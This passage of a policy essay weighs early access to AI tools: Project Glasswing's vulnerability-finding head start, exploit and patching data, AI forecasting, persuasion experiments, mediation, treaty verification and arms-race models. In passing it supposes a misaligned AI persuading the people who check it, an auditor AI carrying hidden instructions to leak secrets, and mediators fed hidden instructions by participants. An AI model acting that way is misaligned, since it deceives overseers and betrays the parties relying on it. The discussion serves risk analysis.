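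Another reason may be that some of the 26 had access all along. The comparison group includes Cloudflare, which handles a large share of the internet's traffic. Yet Anthropic's May update cites Cloudflare as a partner that found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them of high or critical severity. If others among the 26 were also unnamed partners, the comparison understates the effect of access on disclosures.

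Cloudflare also shows how much the public register misses, since Mosk's data contain no Cloudflare flaws for April and May. A company that finds a flaw in a service it runs can fix it without telling anyone, and the fix protects every customer immediately. Mosk's count is therefore a better guide to browsers and operating systems than to cloud services.

Outside researchers, many of whom earn bounties by reporting flaws to software makers, now competed with staff who had a better tool, and they changed where they searched. Mosk followed 7,237 of them. Someone who had worked only on Glasswing firms' code reported 57 percent fewer flaws there after the launch and about two and a half times as many in other non-Chinese firms' code. The researchers were as likely as before to stay active. The head start may therefore have helped some companies that never had the model, because experienced people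 turned to their software, but the evidence for this is thin. Even the researchers most focused on Glasswing firms reported only about one fewer flaw there every two years, and part of the decline seems to have begun before the launch.

### What attackers did

A head start is supposed to reduce attacks, so the number of flaws that attackers exploit matters more than the number disclosed. Mosk uses two public catalogues to date the first known attack on each flaw. The table shows percentage-point changes in the share of the Glasswing firms' flaws that attackers exploited.

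| Share of disclosed flaws exploited | Against Chinese firms | Against 26 large non-Chinese firms |
|---|---|---|
| Before or on the day of disclosure | down 0.8, from 1.2% | down 0.9, from 1.4% |
| Within one month | down 0.9, from 1.4% | down 0.6, from 1.6% (could be chance) |
| Within three months | down 0.8, from 1.7% (could be chance) | down 1.2, from 1.9% |

The share of flaws exploited within a month fell by about two thirds relative to the Chinese firms. Mosk calls the fall "suggestive rather than established", because there are only 13 treated firms and attacks are rare. In the main window, attackers exploited only eight of the Chinese firms' flaws within three months of disclosure.

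A fall in the share of flaws exploited also does not mean fewer attacks. If disclosures rise by 120 percent and attackers exploit as many flaws as before, the share exploited falls by about 55 percent. Mosk finds that something like this happened. Both before and after the launch, the Glasswing firms together disclosed about 6.5 flaws a month that attackers exploited within three months.

That number is too small for a precise answer. Mosk's estimate for it, compared with the large non-Chinese firms, is consistent with anything from a fall of about two thirds to a rise of nearly 40 percent. Landolt and colleagues' model predicted that a 24-week head start would cut attacks by about a fifth, an effect too small to detect in this comparison. Many attacks between April and September used flaws that attackers had found before the launch, so any benefit from finding flaws first would take longer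 to appear.

Every disclosure tells attackers where a flaw was, so more than doubling the disclosures could have led to many more attacks on the Glasswing firms' products. Mosk can rule out a doubling of attacks, which is still useful evidence against that worry. VulnCheck also found that attackers had exploited only 2 of the 442 flaws it traced to Anthropic, although many of the 442 had been public for only a short time.

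Across all software, attackers exploited more flaws in 2026 than the year before. Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026) summarises data from Google's threat-intelligence group, which recorded 141 exploited flaws from January to August, compared with 127 in all of 2025. The monthly average rose from about 11 to about 18. Monthly disclosures more than doubled, from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August, but Google saw attackers exploit only 0.23 percent of the flaws disclosed in 2026.

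Most of that growth came from flaws that were already public. Attacks on these known flaws rose from roughly 3 a month to 7, while attacks that began before disclosure rose from 8 to 11. Google's researchers think attackers may be using AI to develop attacks faster from published fixes and announcements. In one case, an AI research agent found a flaw, and attackers exploited it within four days of its disclosure.

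A head start gives defenders little protection against attackers who learn about a flaw from the patch that fixes it. Google's and Mosk's findings are compatible, because Google counts attacks on every company's products while Mosk's main results cover 13 firms. Together they suggest that the largest software makers coped with the large number of disclosures, while attackers found more opportunities in other companies' products.

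None of these comparisons shows what would have happened if Anthropic had released Mythos Preview to everyone in April. Mosk compares firms that had the model with firms that didn't, but attackers didn't have it in either case. The argument for the head start depends on the attacks criminals might have carried out with the model, which no data can show directly. Tests of the model's attacking ability make it likely that some would have happened, but they don't show how many.

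### Repairs that pile up, and repairs that break things

Mosk finds that software makers fixed reported flaws as fast as before, and his estimates rule out a slowdown of more than about 13 percent. Versions of Linux such as Debian and Ubuntu also passed on fixes as quickly as before, typically within a day. These results cover only disclosed flaws. His estimates imply about 470 extra disclosures a month across the 13 firms, whereas Anthropic's partners reported more than 10,000 severe flaws in about a month. Many flaws were probably still in a queue and missing from the public register.

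Software users are slower still. *Six Months After Mythos, Here’s How AI Is Shaking Up Vulnerability Management* (Alspach, 2026) reports that many companies take weeks or months to install patches, and that progress since April has varied greatly between companies. An editorial in the American newspaper Times Leader says that many organisations normally take 30 to 60 days to patch critical flaws. It cites a study which found that companies fully fixed only 26 percent of the flaws that attackers were known to be exploiting last year.

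Patching quickly is risky because a repair that closes a security hole can also stop a program from working. Software makers and their customers therefore normally test repairs before installing them. In July, Microsoft fixed a record 622 flaws in one monthly release. *Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026) reports that outages hit Microsoft, Apple, JPMorgan Chase, the US Federal Aviation Administration and the National Security Agency within about a week in November, and cites *Wall Street Journal* coverage suggesting that the rush to patch caused them.

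That link is unproven, since large organisations also have outages in ordinary weeks. If the link is real, some of the harm from a head start falls on the people it is meant to protect. An hour without payments is usually better than a successful break-in, but most flaws never lead to a break-in. When attackers exploit only one flaw in 431, an organisation that rushes every repair may lose more to faulty updates than it would have lost to attacks. It makes more sense to rush repairs only for flaws that are easy to reach from outside or already under attack, and to test the other repairs properly.

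The flood may not last, because old software contains a limited number of mistakes and programmers can now scan new code before they release it. According to Hendrix and Faler, Linux creator Linus Torvalds saw signs in November that the flood had peaked. But Anthropic's deputy head of security reportedly warned the same month that a "tsunami" was a few months away and that there wouldn't be enough time to patch critical infrastructure.

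### How long the lead lasted

The dates below show how access to Mythos Preview widened and how rival models developed.

| Date in 2026 | Event | ExploitBench score |
|---|---|---|
| March | Launch partners begin using Mythos Preview | 57.2 |
| 7 April | Anthropic announces Project Glasswing | |
| 23 April | OpenAI releases GPT-5.5 | 40.7 |
| 28 May | Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.8 | 38.1 |
| 2 June | About 150 more organisations get Mythos Preview | |
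| 16 June | The Chinese company Z.ai releases GLM-5.2 | 21.4 |
| 6 October | Anthropic opens its strongest models to more vetted security teams | |

The public versions of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 also restrict dangerous uses. Open models like GLM-5.2, which people can download and run themselves, are the greater concern because nobody can withdraw them or monitor their use. The UK AI Security Institute found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4, the leading Chinese models, performed about as well on cyber tasks as American models released four to seven months earlier.

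If that gap holds, an open model as strong as Mythos Preview would appear between August and November 2026. Partners had Mythos Preview from March, so their head start over anyone relying on open models would be about five to eight months. It might be longer, because Mythos Preview was an unusually large advance and GLM-5.2 still scored less than half as much in June. Anthropic expected a longer lead over its rivals. It warned in June that other companies could have comparable models within 6 to 12 months, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic scales Project Glasswing to 150 partners across 15 countries*.

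Organisations that joined later had less time. On the same estimate, a water company that got access in June would have had two to five months, and one that got access in October might have had none. Smaller hospitals and utilities could not apply for the broadest new tier until October, although they are among the slowest to install fixes.

A head start of five to eight months is long enough to repair a single flaw and install the fix, but clearing the whole backlog takes far longer. A maintainer takes about two weeks to write a repair, and many organisations install critical ones within another 30 to 60 days. Between early September and early November, Anthropic's ledger gained 4,613 public entries, while the number of flaws Anthropic had found grew by 11,813. At that pace, the ledger would need about another year to cover what Anthropic had already found, even if Anthropic stopped searching.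 Anthropic updates the ledger in irregular batches, so this estimate is rough, but most of its open-source findings will probably still be in the backlog when the head start ends.

Maintainers could have used the time better by fixing the most dangerous flaws first. But that requires reliable severity ratings, and Claude rated far more flaws as severe than the maintainers did. More paid reviewers in March might have protected more people than a longer head start.

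The October tiers are meant to widen access without ending defenders' lead. Todd reports that on a test of multi-stage attacks, Anthropic's systems blocked the generally available model on the first prompt every time. They stopped 46 of 50 attempts in the tier for ordinary defenders and none in the tier for authorised attack testing, where the model completed 34 of the 50. If the blocks also hold against determined criminals, a company can give many more defenders a strong model and still keep its most dangerous abilities from attackers. Anthropic ran these tests itself, and the results have little bearing on open models, whose users can remove such blocks.

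### Would it work in biology?

Software defenders are unusually well placed to benefit from a head start. A maintainer can check a suspected flaw on a computer, copy the repair to millions of machines at almost no cost, and fix that flaw permanently. By contrast, a new vaccine has to pass laboratory tests and clinical trials, and every dose has to be manufactured and administered. Even the first Covid-19 vaccines, which were developed extraordinarily fast, took about eleven months from publication of the virus's genome to authorisation, and many countries then waited a year or more for enough doses.

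In Commey's formula, defenders' chance of finishing in time depends heavily on how quickly they can put their protection in place. Suppose attackers need six months on average to get a substitute for a tool, and defenders get the original tool six months before its public release. If defenders need ten weeks on average to put their protection in place, they have about a 70 percent chance of finishing first. If they need three years, the chance is about 10 percent, and it rises only to 14 percent if the developer never releases the tool.

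Defenders in biology also have less to work on during a head start. Browser maintainers can look for existing flaws before any attacker does, but nobody can vaccinate people against a pathogen that hasn't been designed yet. Defenders could prepare measures that work against many pathogens, such as better air filtration, protective masks and disease monitoring, but those depend mostly on money and construction, and early access to an AI model would speed them up only slightly.

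Finishing late also has different consequences for software and pathogens. When a hospital misses a software patch, attackers may break into that hospital. A pathogen can spread from an unprotected city to protected ones, so covering most people in time may not be enough.

Screening DNA orders is one biological defence that can be updated as quickly as a web browser. Companies that make DNA to order can check each request for dangerous sequences. If a new model made it easier to disguise a dangerous order, giving these companies the model a few months early could let them update the check before anyone else had access. Every major supplier would still need to install the update, because a buyer refused by one company can try another.

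The software results are a reason not to rely on a head start for most other biological tools. Even though repairs were nearly free and some of the world's richest companies took part, finding problems was much faster than fixing them. Vaccines and treatments require far more work after discovery, so a lead of five to eight months would usually run out before they reached anyone.

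## Do tools for understanding and agreement work, and soon enough?

The partners in Project Glasswing found software flaws much faster than anyone could repair them. Tools for understanding and agreement have a similar problem, because a good forecast or a well-drafted treaty lowers risk only if somebody acts on it.

### Forecasting

Forethought's *Design sketches for a more sensible world* (2026), an overview of tools that near-term AI could support, imagines "ambient superforecasting". Anyone could type in a question about the future, as they would into a search engine, and get an answer as good as a superforecaster's. (Superforecasters are people with an outstanding record of predicting events.)

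AI systems have nearly reached that standard on short-range questions. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, ran a tournament in early 2026 in which 173 bots forecast on 297 questions, such as how many cars Tesla would deliver that quarter. Ten professional forecasters, whose forecasts the bots couldn't see, answered 99 of the same questions. On average, a team of the best bots scored 1.25 points lower than the professionals' combined forecasts, a gap small enough to be due to chance. In mid-2025 the gap was 20 points.

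Metaculus scores forecasts on a logarithmic scale, so the gaps can be converted into probabilities. On yes-or-no questions where the professionals gave the eventual outcome a 40 percent chance, the 2026 bots would typically have given it about 39 percent, and the mid-2025 bots about 34 or 35 percent. Individually, nine of the ten professionals still beat every bot.

On 5 September 2026 an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth. *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, in Hindustan Times, reports that the winning developer had spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on his bot. It also reports that a forecast from human superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, while one AI company charges a few dollars and takes ten minutes. But the people who enter the cup aren't necessarily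 the world's best forecasters, and its questions look only four months ahead.

A third comparison is more disputed. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported in July that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on the institute's benchmark. The superforecasters had made their predictions in 2024, so the institute had to extrapolate their performance to 2026. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters had worked largely alone and seldom updated their forecasts, although they do better in teams. Good Judgment has a financial interest in the answer because it sells human forecasts, but the institute also calls the old baseline a weakness and plans a new round this autumn.

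Good Judgment also suspects that some systems copy prediction markets. The benchmark shows entrants the market price on some questions, and one older model's forecasts correlated almost perfectly with those prices. *The copier line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of the benchmark, finds that none of the 527 forecasters tested, including the superforecasters, reliably beat the price they were given. These questions are therefore a poor test of anyone's independent judgment. The Metaculus tournament is better evidence because the bots could not see the professionals' answers.

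Governments facing a possible catastrophe need answers to harder questions, including causal ones such as whether restricting chip exports would make war more likely. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that about a year ago AI systems did much worse on conditional questions, which ask what will happen if something else happens first. The experts it consulted expected gradual improvement but thought AI was still behind top superforecasters. Human and AI forecasters have also repeatedly underestimated AI progress. This summer they gave AI only a 5 percent chance of solving one of mathematics' Millennium Problems this year, which Astral Codex Ten counts among their failures.

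Forecasts of rare disasters are hard to score. If a bot gives a 1 percent chance to each of 300 unrelated disasters, about three should happen, but even six wouldn't clearly prove it wrong.

Getting officials to use a forecast may be harder than making it accurate, as a forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen argues in Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines*. Suppose officials see a good forecast in half of the crises they face, it changes their decision one time in ten, and the new decision halves the danger. Forecasting would then reduce the danger from crises by 2.5 percent. If officials saw a good forecast in every crisis, that benefit would double, which is probably far more than a slight gain in accuracy would achieve.

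To close this gap, Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2026) proposes a "deep briefing" system that would work like an expert chief of staff. A health minister deciding whether to close airports during an outbreak would explain the decision in a short conversation. The system would read the minister's documents, look for precedents, work out who has a stake and what they want, and test several options. It would then write a short brief that gives its confidence in each point, and the minister could open any point for more detail.

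Forethought sees two main obstacles. Much of what matters in a decision is hard to put into words, so the tool may never receive it. Current models also do worse as situations become more unusual and more dependent on details. An unprecedented catastrophe would be such a situation, so the tool may be least reliable during one.

### Correcting beliefs, and changing them

On the social network X, volunteers write short notes that add context to misleading posts, and other volunteers rate the notes. X shows a note publicly only if raters who have usually disagreed in the past agree that it is helpful. AI systems can now write these notes too, but people still decide which ones appear.

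In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) tested an AI writer on the live platform from November 2025 to January 2026. They compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 human notes, using 108,169 ratings. Raters near the political centre scored the AI notes about 10 points higher on a 100-point scale. The advantage shrank towards both political extremes, especially on the right, but the AI notes received a larger share of "helpful" ratings from left-leaning, neutral and right-leaning raters.

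X nevertheless showed the public 13 percent of the AI notes, compared with 18 percent of the human notes. This is likely because X let AI writers see a post only after enough users had flagged it, so human notes usually came first and collected more ratings. When Li and Bakker counted only raters who had seen every note on a post, the AI notes scored slightly higher. A platform could therefore get more from the same AI writer by letting it see posts earlier.

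The use of AI to write Community Notes has grown quickly. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (2026) reports that AI writers helped increase the number of notes shown broadly on X by 86 percent, mostly on posts for which no person had proposed a note. The system still needs volunteers to rate the notes, much as open-source projects need people to check reported flaws.

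Better notes on X would not necessarily lower the chance of catastrophe. A faked video of a missile launch could worsen a crisis within hours, before enough users had flagged it. Li and Bakker also found that AI notes had little or no advantage on posts about AI-generated content, but a large one on health claims and conspiracy theories. The notes may help more with public debates that last months, such as whether a new vaccine is safe, than with decisions made in an emergency.

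Conversation with AI can also correct false beliefs. In a 2024 trial by Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand, 2,190 people who believed a conspiracy theory explained their reasons to a chatbot, which answered with facts that addressed those reasons. Belief in the theory fell by about 20 percent on average, and the effect was just as strong two months later. But other trials have used AI conversations to make people adopt conspiracy beliefs.

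*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments on how persuasive AI can be, with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. The team was mostly from the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford. In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text, usually for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. The table shows how much further they moved than people who had chatted about something unrelated.

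| Persuader | Average shift, in points |
|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI, in the first two experiments | 13.9 |

The debaters had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, had chosen the topics, and could win up to £1,000. Among participants who initially opposed a position, 48 percent supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking to a person.

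In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years increased the average gift by about 7 pence, and AI increased it by 21 pence.

AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can say. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in less than a second, while debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted persuasion well, and false claims worked about as well as true ones. Participants' sense that their partner had made things up was barely related to how many of the claims were false.

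A correction tool and a propaganda tool work in the same way, and users can't easily tell which one they have. A Community Note on X needs approval from people who disagree with each other, but a private conversation with an AI has no such check, so its accuracy depends on the people who build and run the system. A misaligned AI could also use its persuasive skills on the people responsible for checking it, which would make loss of control more likely.

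The participants were paid volunteers who agreed to a long conversation, which most voters would not do. The AI's effects also faded. Its effect on donations had disappeared by about four and a half months, and its effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 five to ten months later. But a campaign could hold these conversations in the week before a referendum, leaving little time for the effect to fade.

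### Mediation and negotiation

The best-known experiment on AI mediation used Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues published the experiment in 2024, using data from 5,734 people in the UK. Members of small groups wrote down their opinions on a political question. One language model drafted possible group statements, and a second predicted how strongly each member would endorse each draft. The members then criticised the leading statement, and the system revised it.

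According to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026), more than 56 percent of participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) adds that the groups were less divided afterwards, and that the revised statements gave minority views more weight than their numbers alone would justify. The preference for the AI's statements is modest, and the system's greater advantage is that it can serve many groups quickly and cheaply.

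Later work has tried to scale up deliberation. *Habermolt* (2026) points out that AI mediation saves the mediator's time but not the participants', who still have to read, write and come back as the discussion changes. It proposes letting AI representatives deliberate on people's behalf. This saves more time, but a representative that misunderstands its user could agree to something the user would reject.

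People may also refuse to take part. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes a separate study in which some groups were much less willing to join an AI-mediated discussion. The statement may then look like a consensus only because those groups are missing.

Forethought's *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech* builds on the Habermas Machine. The paper uses "defense-favoured" to mean versions of coordination tools chosen because they help people protect themselves more than they help people do harm. In its sketch of "fast facilitation", an AI mediator briefly interviews 3 to 300 people in private, maps where they agree and disagree, identifies who is most likely to know something that would change the group's view, and proposes next steps. If people object to the proposal instead of approving it, the system tries again.

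Thirty health agencies, for example, could use an AI mediator to agree on rules for screening DNA orders. Forethought considers such fast facilitation fairly feasible with current technology. Designers would have to stop participants from getting their way by lying or giving the mediator hidden instructions.

These experiments are very different from treaty negotiations. Participants in the Habermas Machine study had little to gain by lying about their opinions, and nobody had to keep to the final statement. Governments have secrets and strong reasons to bluff. For example, one government might accept up to 60 inspections a year while another needs at least 40. An honest mediator that knew both limits might propose 50. The first government could get a better deal by claiming that its limit was 45. But if the second also bluffed and claimed to need at least 55, the mediator would find no possible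 deal, although both would have accepted 50.

Economists have proved that no mediator can eliminate this problem without giving up some good deals. Forethought hopes instead to make lying rarely worthwhile. It also thinks that the security needed for high-stakes negotiation isn't possible today, and that nobody has worked out how to make an AI delegate serve a person's real interests instead of pleasing them in the moment. It suggests practising on small disputes, such as office temperature.

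### Verification of agreements

An AI auditor could let two governments check that both are keeping to a limit on training dangerous models, without exposing their other secrets. In Forethought's sketch of "confidential monitoring and verification", the two sides first agree on the questions. The auditor reviews all the relevant data, asks for anything that seems to be missing, and writes a report for both sides, including its estimate of how good its access was and whether anyone tried to mislead it. The operator then deletes the data from the auditor's servers.

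Each step could fail. A government might show the AI auditor fake records, or the auditor might carry hidden instructions to send secrets to the other side. To trust the report, both sides would need to know exactly which software was running and on which machine. Forethought considers this one of the harder tools it describes. It proposes starting with prototypes that test whether an AI can recognise a fake environment, and with lower-stakes uses such as financial audits and supply-chain checks.

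The inspector would also need to make very few mistakes. Suppose it checks 10,000 computing jobs, one of which breaks the agreement, and wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest. It would raise about 100 false alarms for one real violation. If human inspectors had to investigate every alarm, they would see many of the secrets the system was supposed to protect.

Forethought's related sketch for democratic oversight is closer to use. An AI system would compare a public body's statements with its internal records and send serious mismatches to human reviewers. Developers could first test it on old scandals whose documents are now public, such as the emails of the energy company Enron. Success would show that the system can find contradictions in genuine records, but not that it can catch a government that expects an inspection and has falsified its records.

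### Who coordinates first

Better coordination also helps people who want to do harm. Forethought warns that companies could use these tools to collude against the public and that a small group could plot a coup. The difficulty of recruiting people secretly now protects against such plots. If plotters must approach 50 people and each has a 5 percent chance of reporting them, the plot has about an 8 percent chance of staying secret. If an AI matchmaker could find recruits who were more willing and cut each person's chance of reporting to 1 percent, the chance of secrecy would rise to about 60 percent.

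Privacy makes this hard to fix. In Forethought's sketch of "background networking", AI helpers search people's private wishes to find promising partners for them. Governments and companies can use those wishes for surveillance if outsiders can see them, but criminals can find each other unnoticed if nobody can. Forethought says it isn't sure how to resolve this.

Its broader defence is that the benefits are very large, some applications have little potential for misuse, and somebody will build these tools anyway, perhaps with less care. The last point is a good reason to influence the design but a weaker reason to hurry, because early work would then bring forward both the benefits and the harms by only a limited time.

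A small group can also adopt a tool in a day, while a parliament may need years. Releasing a general coordination tool earlier could therefore help plotters before it helps the institutions that should stop them. This risk is smaller for tools that work in the open, such as a public facilitation service, than for tools that keep their users' plans secret. Developers could release open tools widely and offer confidential ones only for specific purposes, such as an audit whose questions both sides have approved.

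Another danger is that tools that enforce promises can also enforce threats. In Forethought's sketch of automated arbitration, an AI judge can trigger a payment held in escrow as soon as it finds a breach, which makes it safer to deal with a stranger. A government could use the same mechanism to set up a cyberattack that will start automatically unless its rival gives way. If two governments did this at once, neither could back down.

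Automatic enforcement can also lock in choices too early. Suppose governments agree today on a limit for the computing power used to train a model, and nobody can change it. If better algorithms keep cutting the computing power needed for a given result by two-thirds each year, then after three years a developer could stay within the limit and train a model that would have needed 27 times the limit today. A limit that is too strict could be just as hard to correct if AI turned out safer than expected. Expiry dates and scheduled reviews would reduce this risk but make each promise less firm.

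Early access to strategic insight could also favour whoever already holds power. A government that can predict protests could use the forecasts to address grievances or to arrest organisers. Understanding a crisis better than its rival may help a government avoid a war, or may lead it to conclude that it can win one. In Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future*, one of Preseen's founders says he worries that Russia or China may have better systems. Publishing forecasts about shared dangers would spread the benefit, but governments are unlikely to publish forecasts that give them an advantage.

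### Years to adoption

The same Preseen founder told Hürriyet Daily News that hedge funds are usually the quickest buyers, because they can act fast when they see a way to make money. The British government has used Mantic, a rival company, but a contract doesn't mean that ministers rely on its forecasts.

Older forecasting methods spread slowly in government even after they had proved accurate. US intelligence agencies opened an internal prediction market in 2010 and closed it in 2020. Government agencies have adopted generative AI faster. The US Government Accountability Office found that eleven federal agencies reported 32 uses of it in 2023 and 282 in 2024. These counts include trials and routine office work, so they are weak evidence of how soon officials would trust an AI with a decision about war.

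Past treaties give a rough guide to how long verification takes to set up. The Chemical Weapons Convention opened for signature in January 1993 and took effect in April 1997. The United States and the Soviet Union moved faster with their treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which they signed in December 1987 and began inspecting under the following July. But negotiators had already worked on that treaty for years, and inspectors were counting missiles, which are much easier to recognise than a forbidden AI training run.

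How much these delays matter depends on how long the acute risk period will last. If the yearly chances of catastrophe and of a safe exit stay constant, the share of the remaining danger that comes after people adopt a tool is

share still ahead = exp(−a / L)

Here a is the number of years until adoption and L is the average remaining length of the period. The adoption times in the table are guesses based on the evidence above.

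| Tool and user | Years to adoption | Danger still ahead if the period averages 3 years | Danger still ahead if it averages 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-written notes on a social network | Already in use | 100% | 100% |
| Forecasts inside an AI company | 0.5 | 85% | 95% |
| Forecasts in government ministries | 3 | 37% | 74% |
| Negotiation assistant between governments | 4 | 26% | 67% |
| AI inspector for a treaty | 7 | 10% | 50% |

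The percentages are upper limits on how much of the danger each tool could remove, and most tools would remove far less. AI-written notes are available for the whole period but affect only a small part of the danger. An AI inspector might help end the period, but if the period is short, the inspector would probably become available only after most of it had passed.

Bringing a tool forward by a year is worth more when adoption is near. In the three-year case, it would raise the share from 37 to 51 percent for government forecasts, but only from 10 to 14 percent for the inspector. The inspector would have to be almost four times as useful once in place to justify the same effort. It might well be, since a treaty that both sides can check could reduce the danger much more than better forecasts would.

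A very fast takeoff would leave even less time. In Gan's 18-month scenario, an AI company that started using forecasts within six months would have them for the last three months, when most of the danger comes. A ministry that needed three years to start using them would get no benefit.

These delays can be shortened. After a frightening incident, governments could approve a tool in weeks instead of years, but only if somebody had already built and tested it. Bodies that already have the legal powers they need can also start sooner, because they don't have to wait for a new law or treaty. Forethought suggests working with the inspectors general who oversee US agencies, since the law already lets them read withheld documents. They could use AI to check whether an agency had a valid reason for keeping each document secret. This would also test whether an AI can examine secrets and report only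 what it should, which a treaty inspector would also have to do.

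## Can anyone choose the timing?

All four positions on timing depend on someone being able to change when AI tools become available. A funder has to be able to make a treaty-verification tool arrive sooner than it otherwise would, and a company that delays a video generator has to be able to keep similar generators off the market. It may be possible to do one of these but not the other.

### How much sooner

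Forethought estimates that deliberate effort can speed up the most profitable tools by weeks and neglected ones by years. These estimates are judgments, and nobody has measured how much sooner funding made a tool arrive.

A gain can be lost in several ways. If a grant pays for a fact-checker that investors would have funded anyway, it may only replace their money. Even a real lead shrinks as the market catches up, which Forethought suggests might take a year or two. Suppose a grant puts a forecasting tool six months ahead of where it would have been, and ordinary investment closes that gap steadily over two years. The tool would still be more than five months ahead if a crisis came in month 3, but only six weeks ahead if it came in month 18.

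Later automation can make today's work easy to copy. If ten people spend a year building a dataset that AI systems could build in a week two years from now, their work makes the dataset available at most about a year earlier. One developer won the Metaculus Cup with less than 150 hours of work, which suggests that one person could make a good forecasting bot available sooner, but also that somebody else could probably have built a similar one soon afterwards.

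Work can also become obsolete before anyone benefits from it. Forethought gives the example of older translation software, which deep learning replaced. A funder can reduce this risk by aiming for results soon or by paying for things that new models will still need.

These forces are weakest for tools that the market underfunds and that depend on slow work. A pathogen monitor is a good candidate, because its benefits go mostly to people who don't buy it and AI can't easily speed up the human participation and biological experiments it may need. A funder can also use the market. If hospitals see in a trial that a monitor works, their orders may pay for further improvements after the grant ends.

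A gain that disappears within two years can still be worth having if it covers the months when a new threat appears or helps negotiators finish a lasting agreement.

### Acting alone

Forethought prefers speeding up good applications to slowing down risky ones partly because one group can do it alone, while a delay usually needs others to agree. It also considers speeding up more cooperative, because almost everyone welcomes a beneficial tool, while people who want a risky technology would oppose delaying it.

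Both reasons apply more strongly to building a tool than to using one. A nonprofit can build an AI inspector alone, but the inspector can't verify anything until two rival governments accept it. Also, not everyone welcomes every protective tool. A tool that finds flaws can help attackers, and a coordination tool can help plotters, so a developer who decides alone to release one imposes a risk on people who had no say in the decision.

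Delay doesn't always need a consensus either. A company with a lead can delay a capability by itself, up to a limit:

delay achieved = the shorter of (time held back, time until a rival offers an equivalent)

If the nearest rival is three months behind, a company that waits six weeks delays the capability by six weeks, but one that waits six months delays it by only three months. If the rival is two weeks behind, a six-week wait delays the capability by only two weeks.

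The more possible rivals there are, the more likely it also is that one will launch a substitute during the delay. Suppose each has a 30 percent chance of doing so, independently of the others. The chance that nobody does is 70 percent with one rival, 17 percent with five, and below 0.1 percent with 20. Only a few companies can train a frontier model, but many can build a companion chatbot on an existing one. The products that supporters of delay most want to hold back are therefore among the hardest to keep off the market.

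Delaying a release can still serve its purpose when someone else offers a substitute. If a small firm launches a chatbot based on an old open model, users get the tool and frontier developers earn nothing from it. The delay fails if another frontier developer takes the sales and spends the revenue on training.

### When a laggard cuts corners

Whether a rival fills the gap also depends on what it loses by coming second. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022, preliminary draft) models two states racing to deploy a risky technology, such as an AI weapon.

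Each state has a knowledge level of 1, 2 or 3. In every period it can wait or deploy any version of the technology up to its level. The most powerful version it can build is the most dangerous, and a version one level below is safer because the state understands it better. A state that reaches level 3 can deploy safely and win for certain. Below level 3, each state has a fixed chance each period of learning enough to move up.

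The winner gets 0 and the loser gets −e, where e is the enmity between the states, from 0 to 1. A disaster gives both −1, so each would rather lose than suffer one. Both states choose at the same time. If one deploys a more powerful version, it gets the first chance to win or cause a disaster. Otherwise, the order is random.

The example below mostly uses the values behind one of the draft's charts. A state's most powerful version has an 11 percent chance of causing a disaster, and a version one level down has a 1 percent chance. Each state has a 1 percent chance of learning per period. The leader is at level 2 and the laggard at level 1. I assume that an attempt with the level-1 version leads to neither a win nor a disaster 86 percent of the time. If the laggard makes an attempt, it has a 3 percent chance of winning and an 11 percent chance of causing a disaster. The leader can use a version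 of the same power with a 13 percent chance of winning and a 1 percent chance of disaster.

If enmity is 0.95, a laggard that waits has an expected payoff of about −0.93, because it will probably lose. Winning would be better by 0.93, and a disaster would be worse by only 0.07. A 3 percent chance of the large gain outweighs an 11 percent chance of the small loss, so the laggard cuts corners. If enmity is 0.5, the expected payoff from waiting is about −0.52. A disaster would be much worse, so the laggard waits.

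Solving the model for these values gives the chance that the race eventually ends in disaster:

| Enmity | One state behind | Both at level 2 | What the laggard does while behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0% | 0% | Waits, as does the leader |
| 0.15 | 3.4% | 6.8% | Waits, as does the leader |
| 0.50 | 6.7% | 6.8% | Waits, while the leader deploys the safer version |
| 0.95 | 41% | 6.8% | Deploys the most dangerous version it has |

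Catching up makes the bitter race much safer, because the former laggard can compete with a version it understands. It adds some risk in the milder races, because a state that was waiting starts to deploy. Here the laggard's behaviour changes at an enmity of about 0.79. That behaviour also depends on how good the laggard's technology is, because a laggard with almost no chance of winning gains nothing by trying.

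Safety research can also backfire in this model. In another of the draft's examples, with enmity at 0.3, the states hold back from their most powerful versions when these have a 21 percent chance of causing a disaster, but always use them when the chance is 16 percent. By the draft's figures, this reduction raises the overall chance of disaster from about 4 to 17 percent. A larger safety improvement would lower the overall risk again.

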